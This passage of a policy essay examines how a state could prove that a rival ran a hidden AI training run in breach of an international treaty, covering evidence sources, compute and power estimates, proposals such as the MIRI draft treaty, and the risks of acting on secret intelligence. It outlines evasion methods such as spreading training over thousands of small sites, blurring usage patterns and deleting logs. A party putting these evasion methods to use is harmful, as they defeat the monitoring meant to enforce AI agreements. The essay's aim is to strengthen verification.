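|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase records | Little if they are public, a source in a bank or trading company if not | Weeks, through new front companies | Often, from trade and company data |
| Satellite and thermal images | Camera quality and timing | Months or years for an existing site | Yes, with commercial images |
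| Electricity data | Little for visible power lines, a spy or hacked utility for exact loads | Months, by generating power on site | In part |
| Insiders | A person, and perhaps a family | Days | Rarely |
| Intercepted messages | A tapped line or broken cipher | Days | Only by states with similar access |
| Access to computer networks | The way in, and everything else it reached | Hours | Hardly at all |

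Purchase records can be surprisingly open. In *Covert Compute*, a report from the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. A government could publish findings like these without exposing a spy, though Chinese offices might then stop posting the records. It would risk more by revealing bank transfers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a secret project may leave a large money trail, because chips and other data centre parts are expensive. But a purchase shows only that somebody owns chips, which they may be using to run a chatbot rather than to train a model.

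Images and electricity data can show where the chips are. According to Scher and colleagues, a site with more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips usually has a large footprint, an electrical substation and a distinctive heat signature. They consider electricity data less sensitive than other intelligence and easier to share. That is true of a power line anyone can photograph, but a rival's hourly meter readings would be more sensitive, since an accuser would probably need a source inside the utility to get them.

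Few insiders would know enough to say what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. They also cite a 2025 interview in which the head of an Amazon AI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build a leading model. With so few suspects, security officers could soon trace a published detail to its source. There are more electricians and cooling technicians, so they are safer to quote, but most would know only that the building holds a lot of chips.

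An intercepted message might tie a site to a particular run, for instance if an engineer reported the run's progress. Access to the project's computers would be better, because logs could show how many chips ran, for how long and on what task. But the accuser would also lose this access fastest if it published the logs, because the accused could disconnect the machine the same day it recognised its own files. The accuser would also be admitting that it had broken into a competitor of its own companies.

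### A hundred thousand chips for ninety days

Suppose a state secretly runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run totals

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

This is about 300 times the limit in the MIRI draft. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site draws 140 megawatts, roughly as much as a small city.

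These figures fit the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The chip uses 700 watts, and the rest goes to servers, networking and cooling. Nvidia's later B200 does a little over twice as many operations a second at the same numerical precision and uses about 1,000 watts. About 45,000 B200s could finish the run in the same time on some 90 megawatts, if the other equipment again doubled the draw. If performance per watt then improved by 50% a year, which is only an assumption, the same run would need about 27 megawatts three years later.

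An accuser that knew the exact power draw could still misjudge the size of the run. Scher and colleagues' timings for the H100 assume lower-precision arithmetic, which makes the chip about twice as fast, and 50 percent utilisation. On those assumptions, the same 100,000 chips would do almost 8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The uncertainty is a factor of 2.5, about the same as the error that made legal Soviet tests look illegal in the earlier example about rock.

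A satellite could easily photograph the data center but could not show whether its chips were training a new model or answering questions for millions of users, because both jobs use the same chips, power and cooling. Repeated thermal images might offer a hint, since user demand tends to rise and fall over the day while a training run is steadier. But an operator could mix the two jobs to blur the pattern.

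The clearest differences between training a model and serving users are inside the data centre. Scher and colleagues say that with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes meters that operators could attach to data centre equipment to work out the type of job from its power use. An accuser without such access would need an insider, an intercept or a way into the network, which are the sources it can least risk exposing. The evidence it can safely publish would mostly prove that the accused has a large data centre, which the accused might freely admit.

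How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. If states may build whatever they like and must declare only large training runs, the accuser has to prove what the chips were doing. The MIRI draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Under that rule, an undeclared 140-megawatt data centre is a violation even if its chips are idle. Commercial images might then persuade a third state to ask for an inspection. The accused could still claim the building was an aluminium smelter, which uses similar amounts of power, but a visitor would see the difference at once.

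A complete shutdown would be easier still to check. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools are not ready. He says he is not an expert, but his reasoning is sound. If every large data centre is supposed to be off, a warm one is suspicious whatever it is computing. However, people would lose the services they now use.

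The height of the limit matters too. With the H100 figures from the example, clusters of different sizes would need the following times:

| Chips | Power | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 3 × 10^26 | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 90 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 2.5 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 25 years | Unclear |
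| 100 | 140 kW | 9.5 months | 250 years | May start to be quite difficult |

If the limit on training computation is around 10^26 operations, a state can break it quickly only at a site that satellites can find. If the limit is 10^24, a state could break it in a month in a building that draws 1.4 megawatts, and satellite images may be of little use. People who fear advanced AI have good reason to want the lower limit, particularly as better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. But an accuser would find it harder to demonstrate a violation of the lower limit without secret evidence.

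### How it differs from a nuclear test

The United States could name the Makanchi station because it belongs to a network whose data many governments receive. No such network monitors data centres. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon 2026) contrasts the remote monitoring of the test ban with the intrusive inspections of the INF Treaty. An AI agreement would start without either. A third state could buy satellite images, many of them from American companies, but it would have no record of its own from the day of the alleged breach.

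A training run also leaves no physical trace comparable to the radioactive gases that can show an explosion was nuclear. A data centre gives off heat, but the heat is the same whatever the machines are computing. Investigators would have to look for proof in the machines or in what people said about them.

Spreading a training run over many sites is the nearest equivalent to muffling a nuclear test in a cavity. If the 100,000 chips sat in groups of 16, the state would need 6,250 sites, each drawing about 22 kilowatts, which is too little to stand out. The slow connections between sites would waste some computing power, so the state might need more chips or more time. An accuser that found one site would still have to prove that it belonged to a network. But thousands of sites need landlords, deliveries and repairs, while muffling a nuclear test requires only one cavity and a small crew. *Catching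 illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a MIRI post, argues that nobody could guarantee that all the technicians who had to visit the sites would stay silent.

Governments own or control nuclear weapons laboratories, but companies build most advanced AI, so both sides would have commercial secrets to protect as well as military ones. The accused could refuse inspectors on the grounds that they might learn how its best company trains models, and that risk would often be real. The accuser's evidence might depend on a chip seller's customer list or a cloud provider's logs, and those companies may not want their customers to know what they hand over.

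Daley warns that even a series of simple compliance reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and hiring data. Coe and Vaynman described this trade-off between transparency and security, but here a rival can also store the reports and analyse them again when it has better AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would avoid much of this by making all AI research public under a US-Chinese deal, which would leave fewer secrets for inspectors to steal. However, a state that hides a run will not publish its results.

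The accuser would also gain more from a false charge. If American officials got a Chinese training run stopped, American developers would gain months on a competitor, whereas persuading the world that China tested a warhead puts no American company ahead. The same IFP report that recommends that American agencies watch for Chinese breaches of AI commitments also recommends that they look for evasion of chip export controls and that the United States extend its lead in AI. These aims may all be reasonable, but a third state would have trouble telling a charge meant to protect an agreement from one meant to protect a lead. China would face the same suspicion if it accused the United States.

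Digital evidence is easy to forge. Stations in several countries recorded the 1997 tremor near Novaya Zemlya, so no government could have invented it. A training log is a text file, and a competent engineer or an AI model could write a convincing one in an afternoon. An accuser with access to the accused's network could even have planted the log there. To show that the log was genuine, the accuser might have to explain how it gained that access, which is what it most wants to hide. Iran called the documents about its nuclear work forgeries, and a state accused on the basis of log files would surely say the same about them.

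Evidence of a hidden run also loses its value quickly. The seismic record from June 2020 has not degraded, so the United States could wait almost six years to use it. The operator of a hidden run can delete the logs in minutes and switch the chips to other work the next day. The trained model survives, but the state can copy it and store it anywhere. Daley writes that a system which detects a forbidden run only after the model exists "provides information, not a warning".

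If the accused later uses or releases the model, its abilities may suggest how much computation went into it, but those abilities can be explained in several ways. In the dispute over Kimi K3, Americans attributed the model's strength largely to copying, while others attributed it to good engineering. A hidden run would be one more possible explanation.

After a nuclear test, an accuser can start with a modest claim and release more evidence if nobody listens. A hidden training run leaves less time for this, because action by other governments becomes less valuable as the run nears its end. In the earlier invented sanctions example, publishing the derived facts made sense only if such action was worth at least 35 units to the accuser, and silence was best below 20. Suppose that action is worth 100 units on the first day of a 90-day run and loses value evenly until the run ends. If the probabilities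 and the losses from disclosure are the same as before, the accuser should publish the facts until about day 58, make only a bare claim until day 72, and then stay silent. In reality the value would not fall to zero, because punishing a completed run may deter the next one. But an accuser that spends two months deciding what to declassify may by then lose more from disclosure than it gains.

### What would be easier to prove

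In some ways a hidden training run is more like the missile Russia built in breach of the INF Treaty than like a nuclear test. A 140-megawatt site takes months or years to build and then has to run for weeks, so an ally would have time to investigate independently, as the Dutch did with the missile, and announce its own finding.

The supply of chips is also concentrated. Scher and colleagues write that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential machine. An investigator with these companies' records could compare the number of chips sold with the number declared. But China is developing its own supply chain, and chips made there would leave fewer foreign records.

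The chips already in circulation are a bigger gap. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for the worked example. An agreement could track every new chip and still leave room for a large hidden run, unless governments first found the existing ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the documents of companies that supply other data centre parts and searching declared buildings for hidden rooms. It also acknowledges that data centres would be hard to detect this way if they were underwater or otherwise well hidden, as would training spread over many small clusters.

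Designers could also build chips and data centres that produce records for inspectors to check. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which operators commit in advance to a record of each computation, and inspectors then check a random sample. Operators cannot know which entries inspectors will pick, so falsifying a record risks detection. Inspectors could use the system to distinguish training from serving users and to see which hardware did the work and when.

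Inspectors can do this without seeing the company's data. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes techniques that let one party run agreed code on its private data while the other verifies the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put dedicated hardware in the data centres and send the sensitive computations to a facility that both sides had verified.

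Such records would help an innocent state most. Russia and China had no way to prove that they had not conducted a very small nuclear test, but a state accused of a hidden training run could open the suspected data centre's records and show what its chips were doing at the time, without revealing its models. The records would also reduce the accuser's need for spies at declared sites.

None of it works on an undeclared site, which is where a careful violator would put the run. The technology is also immature. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. *AMC Insights* (2026) adds that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods, whereas inspection methods for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997.

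### What the proposals say about secret evidence

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. It records how many rely on each method to find hidden computing capacity:

| Method | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Aerial surveillance | 5 |
| Monitoring of power use | 5 |
| Whistleblower protections | 5 |
| Human intelligence and interviews | 4 |
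| Cyber or signals intelligence | 2 |
| Monitoring of researchers' employment | 2 |

Apart from whistleblowers, the methods that proposals most often include are the ones whose results a government could most safely publish. These methods are good at finding data centers. Only two proposals include intercepts and hacking, which might show what the chips inside are doing. The others may leave that question to inspectors, who can't answer it until they get access.

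Scher and colleagues call whistleblowers a key source of information. Their draft treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, void any contract that barred them from speaking out, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues expect people to come forward because governments would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI were widespread. That may be too hopeful, since a state running a secret project would choose staff who did not share the fear, or who had relatives it could threaten.

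The MIRI draft does not pay whistleblowers, because others might see payment as bribing citizens to betray their country. But asylum is also a reward, and the case of the Iraqi defector who made up a story about mobile weapons laboratories shows why dramatic claims need checking. Both the MIRI draft and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would allow anonymous reports, which are the hardest to check because nobody can question the source or ask what they stand to gain.

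*Verifying Restrictions* also suggests having intelligence agencies look for secret projects through chip rentals and hiring, and using sting operations to recruit researchers into a fake one. A sting may work against smugglers at home, but it would be poor proof against a foreign government, because a researcher who agrees to join an invented project hasn't shown that a real one exists. The accused could also fairly complain that the accuser had created its own evidence.

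Several proposals give national intelligence a larger role. IFP says that if governments make a deal before the technical tools are ready, intelligence agencies will probably have to play a large part in certifying the other side's compliance. It recommends recruiting sources among Chinese regulators, laboratory executives and IT staff, and giving analysts across several agencies access to the raw reports. This might give an American president good warnings, but it would be less useful to other governments, which would get little beyond the agencies' conclusion, much as they did with Russia's nuclear tests. Giving more analysts access to the raw reports would also increase the number of people who could leak them.

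*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also expects intelligence agencies to search for secret data centres. It cites the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 as a precedent, but the IAEA saw the American evidence only after the bombing. A government that found a hidden data centre might likewise prefer sabotage to an inspection that would warn the accused.

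The MIRI draft would create an office to receive evidence that governments are willing to share, with confidentiality rules like those of the IAEA. But another clause requires the treaty's technical body to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China. Read literally, this would give China secret American evidence about a Chinese training run. Scher and colleagues want the two powers to trust the system because they can see everything in it, but they also want intelligence services to feel safe using it. To achieve both, the draft would need an exception for evidence against either power.

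Daley prefers to give the more sensitive technical assessments to a panel of cleared or jointly trusted experts, which would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they were. He proposes this for testing how well monitoring works, but such a panel could also assess an accusation. Even a stated range of uncertainty would be more than the United States gave about Russia in 2019. Daley admits that the panel would achieve nothing if the parties did not trust it.

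Finding its members might be difficult. AMC Insights says that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The people best able to judge a stolen training log would often be past or future employees of the accused company's competitors.

### Acting on intelligence alone

The MIRI draft would also let states act before anyone had reviewed their evidence. If there is "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build superintelligent AI in breach of the treaty, a state could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the site. It should treat force as a last resort and, except in emergencies, try measures such as sanctions first. It would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but not its evidence. The treaty's Executive Council would review the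 action afterwards.

Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that states would act anyway if they felt threatened. They think spelling out the rules would strengthen deterrence and make abuse harder. They also set short deadlines for answering charges, such as five days for an explanation, so that states might wait for a ruling.

The inspection rules make waiting less attractive. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could order an inspection only by consensus, so each could block an inspection of itself. If China vetoed an inspection of what the American government believed was a hidden training run, the American government would have to accept the risk or act on its own intelligence.

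The evidence a government needs would depend on what it fears. Panda observes that governments find it harder to set aside worst cases when a technology's possible consequences are graver. Leaders who think that superintelligence could kill everyone might act on a 10 percent chance that a run was under way. A third state that considers this danger remote would want far better proof before it accepted an airstrike, and publishing a few more details about the site would not settle that disagreement.

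An attack could also destroy the evidence needed to judge whether it was justified, and the accused might clear away the rest, as Syria did with its bombed reactor. The ruins of a data centre would show that it had held chips, but if the logs were lost too, the council would have to judge the attack using the same secret intelligence that had prompted it.
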